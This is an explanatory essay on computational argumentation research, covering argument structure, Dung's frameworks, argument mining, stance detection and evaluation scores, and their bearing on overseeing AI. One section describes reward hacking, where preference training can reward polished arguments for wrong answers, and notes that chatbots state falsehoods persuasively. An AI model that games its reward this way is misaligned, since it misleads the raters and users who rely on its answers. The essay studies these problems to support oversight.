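# Computational argumentation research before large language models and its bearing on AI alignment

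## What is computational argumentation, and why would alignment research need it?

Computational argumentation is the use of computers to analyse, evaluate and produce arguments. The field draws on philosophy, logic, law and linguistics, and most of its work predates large language models. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, now deals with models that can argue fluently for almost any answer. People have to judge those arguments, and computational argumentation researchers spent decades studying what judging an argument involves.

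### The parts of an argument

Someone might write to a local newspaper, "The city should subsidise preschool. Children who went to preschool do better at school later on."

The first sentence is the claim, the statement the writer argues for. The second is a premise, a statement the writer offers in support. The claim does not follow from the premise alone. A reader has to supply an unstated premise, such as "the city should pay for whatever improves children's schooling". Lawrence and Reed (2019), in *Argument Mining*, a survey of programs that extract arguments from text, give several reasons why people leave premises out. Often the premise seems too obvious to mention. Sometimes the argument has more force without it, and sometimes the writer is hiding that the argument is unsound.

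Suppose two people reply. One writes that the city should not subsidise preschool, because primary schools need the money more. This is a rebutting attack, because its conclusion is incompatible with the claim. The other writes that the families who use preschool are richer to begin with, so their children would have done well anyway. This is an undercutting attack. It challenges the step from premise to claim, so a reader who accepts it loses a reason to believe the claim but gains no reason to believe the opposite. Lawrence and Reed trace the distinction to the philosopher John Pollock.

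Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. The letter writer is for the subsidy and the first critic is against it. The second critic might be either, since people sometimes attack bad arguments for things they support. Stance records what someone thinks, and the argument gives their reasons. Researchers developed argument mining because they wanted to recover those reasons. It automatically identifies arguments, their parts and the relations between the parts.

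The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a finer breakdown in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains its six elements with Toulmin's example. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject, justifies the step from datum to claim. The backing for the warrant is the nationality statutes. The qualifier, "presumably", shows how strong the step is, and the rebuttal gives exceptions, such as Harry's parents being aliens. In the preschool letter, the unstated premise serves as the warrant. Despite its name, Toulmin's "rebuttal" is closer to Pollock's undercutting attack than to his rebutting one, because it gives circumstances that set aside the warrant's authority.

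Toulmin wanted to show that formal deduction is a poor model for most reasoning. Most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning new information can overturn the conclusion even when nobody reasoned badly. Toulmin also held that standards differ between fields. For example, a taxonomy backs the warrant that a whale will be a mammal, while a statute backs the one about Bermudans. The six-part scheme is still a standard reference, but few projects use all of it. In *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation*, Lopes Cardoso, Sousa-Silva and colleagues (2023) found that most projects that label arguments in texts simplify their chosen theoretical model in different ways, which makes their collections hard to combine.

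### Which arguments survive

Unlike Toulmin, Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored the internal structure of arguments. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" lists which argument attacks which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if every argument that attacks it is attacked by some member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. For a finite framework, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes gives the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments to accept.

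Three arguments are enough to see it work:

- a: The city should subsidise preschool, because children who attended do better at school.
- b: That comparison misleads, because the families who use preschool are richer.
- c: A lottery decided which children got places, so family income cannot explain the difference.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. The first round accepts only c, which has no attacker, so F(∅) = {c}. The argument a is not yet accepted, because b attacks it and the empty set contains no argument to defend it. In the second round c defends a by attacking b, so F({c}) = {c, a}. A third round adds nothing, so the accepted set is {c, a}. The argument b is excluded because c attacks it and no argument attacks c.

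When two arguments attack each other and no other arguments are involved, the grounded extension is empty because the cautious approach accepts neither. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who as a Quaker should be a pacifist and as a Republican should not be. Dung also defined a bolder option, the preferred extension, which is a set of arguments that is as large as possible while containing no internal attacks and defending all its members. The Nixon case has two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

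Dung's guiding principle was the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. This is also the theory's main limit as a guide to truth. In the preschool case, c wins because nobody answered it. If the lottery never took place but nobody points this out, the grounded extension is still {c, a}. Dung's definitions determine what follows from a given pattern of attacks. Whoever draws up the framework has to decide whether the lottery happened and whether b really damages a.

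The abstraction made the theory general, and Dung showed that several existing methods for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes abstract argumentation as "arguably the most consequential development" in its branch of argumentation theory.

### Two research communities

Dung's paper became the centre of a community that works mostly with logic. Its main venues are the conference on Computational Models of Argument and the journal *Argument & Computation*, according to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024). *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) reviews the community's work, much of which concerns law, where programs model how lawyers argue from past cases, and multi-agent systems, where several programs exchange arguments under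 fixed rules of dialogue. In medicine, a system called Capsule listed arguments for and against each drug a family doctor might prescribe. It improved clinicians' prescribing in a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledged that no system of legal argument was in everyday use in 2017, partly because a realistic one would need vast amounts of common-sense knowledge.

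The other community works on language. In the 2000s its researchers were teaching programs to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and some also wanted programs to find the reviewers' reasons. In 2006 Kim and Hovy built a system that searched online reviews for sentences explaining why a reviewer liked or disliked a product. From 2014 the community had its own yearly workshop at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Scientia Potentia Est* (Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2021) divides the community's work into mining arguments, assessing them, reasoning about them and generating them. The survey leaves out abstract argumentation unless a study has a strong link to natural language, a reasonable indication of how separate the two communities are.

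Formal argumentation and argument mining do have some overlap. Chris Reed co-wrote both the 2017 review of formal work and the 2019 survey of argument mining. The two also fit together in principle, since a mining program can turn text into a graph of arguments and attacks, and a solver can then compute which arguments survive. Atkinson and colleagues described this pipeline, but conceded that recognising the relations between arguments in real text often required interpretation beyond the systems of the day. An alignment researcher who searches for "argumentation" will therefore find two literatures, and could easily learn from one while missing the other.

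Large language models have since changed the language side most. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from separate programs, each trained for one task on its own labelled data, to general models that researchers instruct in plain language. The call for papers for the 2026 ArgMining meeting, *The 13th Workshop on Argument Mining and Reasoning* (2025), widened the workshop's subject to include reasoning by humans and machines.

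| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Toulmin publishes *The Uses of Argument* | Verheij |
| 1980s | AI researchers study logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion | Verheij |
| 1995 | Dung publishes the theory of abstract argumentation | Dung |
| 2006 | Kim and Hovy extract reasons from online reviews | Lawrence and Reed |
| 2014 | First argument mining workshop, in Baltimore | Lopes Cardoso and colleagues |
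| 2015 | First contest for programs that solve Dung-style frameworks, with 18 entrants | Atkinson and colleagues |
| 2019 | IBM's automated debater, Project Debater, meets a human champion live | Lopes Cardoso and colleagues |
| 2025 | A survey covers argument mining in the era of large language models | Li and colleagues |
| 2026 | Thirteenth workshop, now on "Argument Mining and Reasoning" | ArgMining |

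### Scores and agreement

Results on the language side come as scores, and two of these recur constantly. The first measures how well a program finds things. Suppose a set of essays contains 100 claims, and a program marks 80 sentences as claims, of which 60 really are. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real claims that it found, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

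F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.9 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here because most sentences in most texts are not claims. *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a set of University of Mannheim lecture slides, gives the example of a search engine that returns nothing, which is 98% accurate if 98% of documents are irrelevant to the query. A system can also inflate its precision by marking only the surest case, or its recall by marking everything, but the harmonic mean of the two is low if either is low. Kim and Hovy's system scored 0.71 at finding the sentences that gave reasons and 0.61 at sorting them into reasons for and against.

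Someone has to decide which sentences "really are" claims, and that is where the second score comes in. Researchers ask several people to label the same text and check how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since people who label at random will also agree some of the time. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of sentences, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a widely used scale that Lawrence and Reed quote, 0.6 is at the top of the "moderate" band.

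The correction matters most when annotators are marking something rare. Artstein describes a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. The correction also matters when evaluating programs. In 2006 Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar built one that sorted citations in scientific papers into twelve functions, such as criticism or use of earlier work. By Lawrence and Reed's account it was right 77% of the time, but its kappa was 0.57, against 0.72 for human annotators.

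### Judging a model's arguments

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer x a number r(x), on the assumption that

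probability that a rater prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

The reward model learns what raters preferred, which is a decent proxy for quality when raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, a polished argument for a wrong answer may score higher than a clumsy argument for the right one, and training then favours polish. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, because the score rises without the task being done any better. Raters also disagree with one another, as annotators do, and a single score per answer hides this.

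A model's work becomes harder to check as its knowledge surpasses that of the people checking it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions before a weaker judge.

Suppose a city official's AI adviser recommends the preschool subsidy and cites the lottery study. To judge the advice, the official, who is not an economist, has to notice what the argument leaves unstated and find out whether the study exists and supports the claim. The official may have been persuaded partly by good writing, and the stated reasons may have had little to do with how the system reached its answer. These difficulties would also arise with a human adviser, and researchers on argument mining, evidence, argument quality and persuasion had studied versions of them before large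 language models.

Argumentation researchers have begun to make the connection themselves. In *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, Yu, van der Torre and Markovich warn that chatbots often state falsehoods as fact, with inconsistencies that are hard to detect, and that users given a ready-made answer tend to follow its logic. They suggest drawing on argumentation schemes, common patterns of reasoning that each come with critical questions for probing weak points. ArgMining's organisers found it worrying that the models of 2025 were better at producing convincing arguments than at identifying fallacious ones. A supervisor who used one of these models to check another's arguments would have depended on its ability to identify fallacies.

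### Inherited, rediscovered or left unused

Resemblance between two fields is weak evidence that one learned from the other. A stricter test is to check what later alignment work did with each older finding. A finding is inherited if alignment researchers both cite and use it; a passing mention in a list of related work is not enough. It is rediscovered if they reach the same result without citing it. It is unused if it is relevant to their problem but they neither cite nor apply it.

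The test uses only published work, so it cannot show what researchers had read. "Rediscovered" therefore means that a citation is missing, and does not imply that anyone was ignorant of the earlier work or copied it. Relevance must also be argued case by case, because a result about student essays may be of little use to someone supervising AI systems.

An alignment researcher might study Dung's framework and reject it because it takes the attacks between arguments as given, when the hard part of supervising a model is finding out whether an attack is any good. That researcher would have used the older work properly, not forgotten it.

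## How does a program find the arguments in a text?

Dung's theory starts from a finished list of arguments and attacks, and ordinary prose does not come with one. Argument mining has to produce it. Most programs do this in steps, each working on the output of the one before, and a short letter about preschool is enough to show them all:

> The council discussed preschool last night. The city should subsidise it, because children who attend do better at school. They already know their letters when they start.

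### From sentences to a tree

The program first splits the text into sentences and words. Sentences alone are too coarse, since the second one contains both a claim and a reason for it. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, therefore had their program tag every word as the beginning of an argument component, the inside of one, or outside any. The letter's first sentence is outside, because it only reports an event. So is the word "because", which joins two components without belonging to either. That leaves three:

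- A: The city should subsidise it
- B: children who attend do better at school
- C: They already know their letters when they start

Next the program labels the components. A is a claim, and B and C are premises. Then it decides, for every ordered pair, whether one component is a reason for or against the other. A careful reader would link B to A and C to B, since knowing their letters helps explain why these children do better. A final classifier labels each link as support or attack, and both links here are support.

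Separate classifiers can contradict each other. If the labelling program correctly labels B and C as premises, but the linking program finds only the link from B to A, then C is a premise that isn't linked to anything. In Stab and Gurevych's experiments, the link classifier left 37% of premises unlinked. To prevent this, they chose all the links in a paragraph together, using a standard optimisation method called integer linear programming. The links must form one or more trees, so each component has at most one outgoing link, at least one component has none, and no chain of links leads back to its start.

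Among the permitted sets of links, the program picks the one with the highest total weight. The weight of a link from i to j is

w(i→j) = ½ r(i→j) + ¼ (s(j) − s(i)) + ¼ c(j)

Here r is 1 if the link classifier found that link and 0 if it did not, and c(j) is 1 if the label classifier called j a claim. The claim score s is higher for components with many incoming links and few outgoing ones. In a paragraph of n components,

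s(i) = (incoming links − outgoing links + n − 1) / (all links found + n − 1)

The program has so far found one link among the letter's three components, so A scores (1 − 0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1, B scores 1/3 and C scores 2/3. The link from B to A then weighs about 0.92. A link from C to A weighs about 0.33 and a link from C to B about −0.08, so the program attaches C to A.

The tree is now consistent but wrong, because C should support B. Stab and Gurevych found that their program made this mistake regularly, because its weights favour links to claims, which flattens chains of reasoning. The test essays had 98 arguments containing a chain, and the program correctly recovered only 35% of them.

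### Early work on legal texts

The first programs attempted much less. Simone Teufel's argumentative zoning, a forerunner, labels each sentence of a scientific paper by its role, such as stating the paper's aims, giving background or contrasting it with other work, but does not link the sentences to one another.

In *Automatic Detection of Arguments in Legal Texts*, Moens, Boiy and colleagues (2007) tried only to detect whether a sentence, read in isolation, contained an argument. Most of their data came from Araucaria, a collection that analysts at the University of Dundee had assembled from newspapers, court reports, parliamentary records, magazines and online discussions. They used 1,899 sentences with an argument and the same number without, so guessing would score 50%.

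They described each sentence by a set of features and trained standard statistical classifiers on them. A ready-made list of words and phrases that often signal arguments, such as "but" and "consequently", gave an accuracy of only 58%. Using every word in the sentence gave 73.1%. The best combination, which included every possible pair of words, the verbs and simple statistics such as sentence length, reached 73.75%. Going from about 9,000 features to 400,000 therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Legal sentences were the hardest to classify, at about 68%, though there were only 138 of them.

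Moens and colleagues also went through 98 of the program's errors by hand. In 21 cases, the program would have needed the preceding text. Another 28 errors came from the word "but" or a modal verb such as "should", which can appear with or without an argument. In 31 cases, they could find no cue in the sentence.

In *Argumentation Mining*, Mochales Palau and Moens (2009) moved on to whole documents, using 47 from the European Court of Human Rights, whose reasoning follows a fairly standard pattern. Accuracy at detecting argumentative text rose to 80%. It had been 90% on an earlier version of the collection, before the same texts were annotated again with better agreement between annotators, so the ten-point drop came from the change in labels.

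To tell premises from conclusions, they added features suited to court documents, such as the type of main verb, references to articles of law, and whether the subject was the court or the applicant. The F1 score for premises was 68%. The published F1 score for conclusions is 74%, but the published precision of 77% and recall of 61% give an F1 score of 68%.

They recovered the structure with a grammar they wrote by hand after studying ten documents. Under one of its rules, a sentence that begins with "However" and follows a premise is also a premise. Other rules match phrases such as "For these reasons". The grammar got about 60% of the structure right, which was respectable for a first attempt. But it depended on the court's habits of phrasing, so few of its rules would apply to the preschool letter.

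### Student essays and the human ceiling

Stab and Gurevych wanted a program that covered every step. They took 402 essays from an online forum where students ask for feedback on their writing. In each essay, a major claim states the writer's position on the topic, other claims support or oppose it, and premises support or oppose those claims. Three annotators, working from 31 pages of guidelines, independently annotated 80 of the essays, and one of them annotated the other 322.

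Annotators agreed closely on major claims (a kappa of 0.88) and premises (0.83), but less on claims (0.64). When one annotator called a sentence a claim, another did the same 52% of the time and called it a premise 31% of the time. Kappa for support links was 0.71.

A program can't be expected to agree with the annotators much more than they agree with each other. Stab and Gurevych estimated this limit by scoring the annotators against one another in the same way as the program. They also tried simple rules based on the usual layout of an essay. The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories in each task.

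| Task | Layout rule | Program | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Label them | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Decide which pairs are linked | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Tell support from attack | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The program came close to the annotators on the first two tasks, but there are reasons for caution. In every row except the first, the program was given the correct components, so the scores leave out errors carried over from the first step. Essays are also unusually predictable. The layout rule for labels, which mostly labels the first component of a body paragraph a claim and the rest premises, scored 0.76 without using any of the essay's words.

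The third row also overstates the program's performance, because it averages the score for linked pairs with the score for unlinked ones, which are far more common and much easier. On linked pairs alone, the program scored 0.59 and the annotators 0.76. Joint optimisation had raised the program's score on linked pairs from 0.51, and it raised the score for claims from 0.61 to 0.68.

The program did worst on attacks, with an F1 of 0.41 compared with 0.70 for the annotators. Only 12% of the arguments in the essays contained an attack, so the program had few examples to learn from.

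### Why links are harder than labels

A program can often infer a component's label from its wording or position, but a link depends on two components. A paragraph with n components has n(n − 1) ordered pairs that could be linked, and a tree uses at most n − 1 of them. With ten components, the program has to find at most nine links among 90 candidates.

Wording is also less helpful. Stab and Gurevych's link classifier did no worse when they removed the features that recorded individual words, and the most useful features concerned position and length. But position can't settle whether C supports A or B in the preschool letter, because that requires knowing something about how children learn. People find such cases difficult too. When one annotator marked a support link, another saw no link 39% of the time. Annotators agreed less in paragraphs with several claims or a chain of reasoning.

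Although the labels are the same in both trees, the wrong link matters to anyone who uses the tree to evaluate the argument. Suppose someone shows that the children do not know their letters when they start. In the correct tree this removes the support for B, but in the program's tree B is unaffected and the claim appears to have lost one of two separate reasons.

### Disagreement over what an argument is

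All these scores measure agreement with annotators, and annotators on different projects follow different definitions. Moens and colleagues used a single sentence as the unit, while Mochales Palau and Moens required at least two propositions. In their example, the statement that a councilwoman voted for a tax increase is only a report by itself, but it becomes a premise when someone adds that nobody who voted for the increase is a desirable candidate. Stab and Gurevych required a claim with at least one premise, and IBM's researchers looked for claims relevant to a given topic.

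Li and colleagues point out that datasets also differ on whether to mark clauses or sentences and on what "support" and "attack" mean. The field has no standard scheme, so a program trained on one dataset learns that dataset's conventions along with whatever it learns about arguments. Feger and colleagues later measured this problem by testing programs across datasets.

Unstated premises are a more basic difficulty. The preschool letter assumes that the city should pay for whatever improves schooling, and that a subsidy would bring in children who would otherwise stay at home. Neither assumption is in the text, so a program that only marks passages cannot find them. Stab and Gurevych acknowledged that their parser could not even detect such gaps. They also cited a study by Habernal and Gurevych of online discussions, in which the claim was left unstated in 48% of the arguments.

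A large language model can write the premise that an argument leaves unstated. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of instructions to OpenAI's GPT models and tried it on 42 short arguments from a textbook. One was that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college does not want to lose their fees. The pipeline added the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities. Two annotators gave the unstated premises it added an average score of 2.86 out of 3.

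That is a good score, but it shows only that the premises were adequate. An argument may have several adequate reconstructions, and its author may have had none of them in mind. If the purpose is to check someone's reasoning, a program that supplies sensible premises could also make a weak argument look better than it was.

### Language models on the older tests

Pirozelli and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their pipeline on Stab and Gurevych's essays and on abstracts of medical trials. They compared it with a parser that Morio and colleagues trained on labelled examples in 2022. The scores are F1 out of 100.

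| Task | Essays: GPT pipeline | Essays: trained parser | Abstracts: GPT pipeline | Abstracts: trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components | 33.0 | 85.2 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Label them | 22.7 | 75.7 | 27.6 | 64.8 |
| Link them | 0.4 | 55.7 | 20.8 | 39.7 |

The test is strict. A component counts only if its boundaries match the annotators' exactly, and a boundary error affects every later step. Pirozelli and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this. When they supplied the correct components, the pipeline's link score on the abstracts rose to 51.5. The trained parser scored 39.7, but it had to find the components itself, so the comparison is not fair.

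The same help raised the link score on the essays to only 22.9, so boundaries cannot be the whole explanation. The essays are much longer than the abstracts, and their annotators linked premises only within a paragraph, a convention that the GPT models may not have followed. The pipeline also produced noticeably different structures when the researchers ran it again.

Language models do far better when they only have to classify a sentence as arguing for something, against it or neither. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sentences about eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. GPT-5.2 was right 78% of the time without training on the task. Its F1 score was 77, against 58 for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The models' most common error was to label a neutral sentence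 as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues suspect the instructions were partly responsible, since a model told to look for arguments may read too much into the text.

Training on labelled examples remains useful. *AMELIA* (2025), which presents a family of language models for argumentation, reports that earlier studies found such training made language models better at both labelling and linking. It can also bring a small model close to the performance of a much larger one. In a test described in *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), programs sorted pairs of components into support, attack and neutral. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, and a trained model with 500 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-4.1's estimated size, scored 0.79.

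Both figures are much better than the link scores on essays, but the task was easier. The texts averaged only about five components each, the programs received those components already identified, and the neutral pairs were only a sample of all the unlinked pairs. The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2, and later models may well do better.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Alignment researchers also have to read long arguments, including the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers and the transcripts of debates between models. A reliable parser could show a supervisor which steps the conclusion depends on and which objections went unanswered.

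*The Argument is the Explanation* builds directly on earlier argument mining research. It makes argument mining one part of a framework for establishing trust in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Its link classifier uses a collection of short argumentative texts that Peldszus and Stede published in 2015. The researchers chose this collection over Stab and Gurevych's essays because its annotators had marked links across a whole document.

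One project is not enough to judge the field by. Researchers can also easily start afresh by giving the whole transcript to a second language model and asking whether the reasoning holds up. This needs no labelled data or agreed definition of a premise, and it may even work better, given how poorly the GPT pipeline linked the essays. But the supervisor gets a verdict with no argument structure to check it against, and so has to trust the second model's reading.

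The older parsers would need changes to work on transcripts of a model's reasoning. The essays in Stab and Gurevych's corpus have about 15 components each, and their program compared only components in the same paragraph. A transcript with 200 steps has 39,800 ordered pairs of steps. A tree may also be the wrong structure, because a model can use one intermediate result in several later steps, while a tree lets each component support only one other.

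Stab and Gurevych's method of testing a parser would be easier to reuse. Several people would mark the links in the same transcripts, and researchers would measure how much they agreed before scoring any program against their annotations. A supervisor who skipped this could have a neat diagram of a model's reasoning without knowing how many of its links were wrong.

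## How does a program tell which side a text takes?

A third person writes to the newspaper about preschool: "It is a disgrace that preschool fees keep poor children at home." The writer is angry, but supports the subsidy. A program for sentiment analysis, which classifies the language of a text as positive or negative, would label this letter negative. Stance detection instead identifies which side the writer takes on a named target, here the subsidy.

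A text can take a side on a target it doesn't mention. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate. The tweet is positive about Bush, but if the target is Donald Trump, the writer is probably against him. The stance also depends on how the target is worded. A tweet about the rights of pregnant women may be for "legalization of abortion" and against "pro-life movement". Tone is a poor guide to stance, even across a whole collection of tweets. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that half the climate tweets in one collection were negative, while 59% supported the view that climate change is a real concern.

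Stance can also help detect attack links, which are hard for argument mining programs to find. Lawrence and Reed suggest that two comments on the same topic are likely to conflict if they take opposing stances.

### Help from other speakers

Thomas, Pang and Lee (2006), in *Get out the vote*, labelled speeches from the US House of Representatives by how each speaker voted on the bill under debate, so they needed no annotators. They acknowledged that politicians do not always vote as they speak.

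The words of a speech may not settle the matter. A speech that praises the flag supports a bill to ban flag burning, but it may oppose a bill to lift such a ban. Thomas and colleagues therefore added links between speeches. Speeches by the same person had to get the same label. When one speaker named another, a second classifier used the surrounding words to judge whether the two agreed. The program then labelled the whole debate at once, choosing the labels with the lowest

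cost = sum of the word classifier's preferences for the rejected labels + sum of the strengths of links between speeches with different labels

Suppose the word classifier scores one speech 0.9 for "support" and another 0.4, and a link of strength 0.5 joins them. Going by the words alone, the program would give them different labels, for a total penalty of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0. Labelling both "support" lowers the penalty to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the program does that.

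On the test debates, the word classifier was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for always guessing the more common vote. Same-speaker links raised accuracy to 67.2%, and adding agreement links raised it to 70.8%. But joining each speaker's speeches into one text gave 70.0% without agreement links and 71.3% with them. Agreement links helped far more on the debates used for tuning, where accuracy rose from 70% to 89%. The test set had only ten debates, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

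In *Recognizing stances in ideological on-line debates*, Somasundaran and Wiebe (2010) looked for better clues within the text, using a classifier that drew on expressions that signal arguing as well as sentiment. Bar-Haim, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims*, cite that study among several to support the view that simple word-based classifiers are hard to beat.

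### A baseline that beat the entrants

The SemEval-2016 contest used 4,870 tweets about six targets, including atheism, the feminist movement and Hillary Clinton. Programs had to label each tweet as for the target, against it or neither. "Neither" mostly meant that the tweet gave no clue to the writer's stance, since annotators found a clearly neutral stance in fewer than 1% of cases. A program's score was the average of its F1 scores on the "for" and "against" labels.

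Nineteen teams entered the main task, which covered five of the targets. The winner scored 67.8 using two neural networks, one of which was first trained on a very large collection of unlabelled tweets. The organisers' baseline scored 69.0. It used a separate classifier for each target and looked only at which short sequences of words and characters appeared in a tweet. Always guessing the more common side for each target scored 65.2, not far below either system. Guessing does well on this measure because most tweets about climate change were "for" and most tweets about the other targets were "against". When scores were calculated separately for each target and then averaged, guessing scored 40.1, the winner 56.0 and the baseline 58.0.

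The baseline scored 74.5 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target itself, but only 43.2 on tweets about someone or something else, where guessing scored 41.3. It had hardly learned to make inferences like the one from Bush to Trump. The organisers also set a separate task on Trump, for which they provided no labelled tweets. A version of the baseline trained on the other five targets scored 28.4 on this task, slightly worse than guessing.

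*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) also includes human sentiment labels for the same tweets. Even when these labels were converted to stances in the most favourable way for each target, the score was only 57.2. All these scores are for the clearer tweets, as they exclude the 28% on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed.

### The Fake News Challenge

In 2017, fifty teams entered a contest to build programs that could judge whether a news article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was unrelated. The programs were meant to help fact-checkers see which news outlets supported a claim.

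A program earned 0.25 points for correctly classifying a headline-article pair as related or unrelated, and another 0.75 for choosing the right label for a related pair. The organisers made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics, so these were easy to spot. About two-thirds of the related pairs were labelled "discuss", and only 2% of all pairs were labelled "disagree".

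Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* that, under this scoring, a program that separated related from unrelated pairs and then answered "discuss" for every related pair would score 0.833, higher than the winning system's 0.820. The winning system's F1 score on "disagree" was 0.035, so it missed almost all the articles that contradicted a headline, which are the ones a fact-checker most needs.

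Hanselowski and colleagues proposed averaging the F1 scores of the four labels instead. On this measure, always answering "discuss" scores 0.444, the winner scores 0.582 and the second-placed system scores 0.604. Hanselowski had worked on the second-placed system, which would have come first on the new measure, but the objection to the old measure is still valid. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the third-placed system, which relied on word counts and a measure of similarity between headline and article. That system scored 0.817 on the original measure, almost the same as the winner.

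People found the task hard too. Agreement among five raters who labelled 200 pairs had a kappa of 0.69, but this fell to 0.22 when the unrelated pairs were excluded. The line between discussing a claim and agreeing with it was evidently unclear, a problem that better programs could not have fixed.

### Three smaller questions

IBM's researchers wanted an automated debater to sort claims for and against topics it had never seen, so they could not rely on words learned for each topic. Bar-Haim and colleagues therefore broke the problem into parts. What is the claim's own target? Is the claim positive or negative about it? And does favouring that target imply favouring the topic's target, or opposing it? If each answer is +1 or −1,

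stance = claim's sentiment × relation between the targets × topic's sentiment

The topic, "The city should subsidise preschool", is positive about subsidised preschool, so its sentiment is +1. The angry letter's target is preschool fees, and its sentiment towards them is −1. Someone who opposes the fees will tend to favour the subsidy, so the targets are opposed and the relation is −1. The product is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1, so the letter is classified as supporting the subsidy. A program that ignored the relation would get −1 and wrongly classify the letter as opposing it.

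Bar-Haim and colleagues had five annotators answer these questions for each of 2,394 claims on 55 topics. The scheme fitted 94% of the claims, and for those the formula gave the right side 99.6% of the time. The targets were opposed in 20% of the claims that fitted. One exception to the scheme was the claim that parents, not government bureaucrats, should decide what is appropriate for their children. It opposes a ban on selling violent video games to minors, but has no target that clearly matches or opposes the topic's.

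The formula is therefore sound, but a program has to fill it in. IBM's program measured sentiment using lists of positive and negative words. To check whether the claim's target agreed with the topic's, it searched 2.2 billion search-engine queries, along with Wikipedia headings, for pairs of terms joined by words such as "vs" or "and". Over all the claims, this search was no better than assuming that the targets always agreed. It mainly helped identify which claims the program could label safely. The program was right 84% of the time on the 30% of claims it was surest of, but 63% of the time on all claims, even though people had supplied the topic's target and sentiment.

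### Classifiers that ignored the target

Most later classifiers learned the whole task at once from labelled examples. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) tested whether such classifiers used the target at all. They trained the language model BERT on pairs of tweets and targets, then trained another version on the tweets alone. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels.

| Dataset | Tweet only | Tweet and target | Always the commonest label |
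|---|---|---|---|
| Company mergers | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.151 |
| SemEval-2016 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Pairs of politicians | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.197 |
| Rumours, 2017 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.213 |
| Rumours, 2019 | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.223 |
| Encryption | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.464 |

The last row means little because the encryption data has only one target, so hiding it removes no information. The first row is much more worrying. Human experts scored 0.736 on tweets about mergers, and a program that was not given the merger in question came close to that. Words such as "approves" and "blocks" revealed the stance on their own, and only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one target.

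One of those few tweets said that the Aetna-Humana deal was still probable and the Anthem-Cigna deal unlikely. It supports one merger and refutes the other, so a program that sees only the tweet must get one of them wrong. Kaushal and colleagues built a harder dataset by pairing tweets with other mergers and with negated targets that reverse the label. Because the same tweet now had different labels, the tweet-only program inevitably fell to about 0.26, close to random guessing. The more revealing result is that the program with access to the target also fell, from 0.72 to about 0.51.

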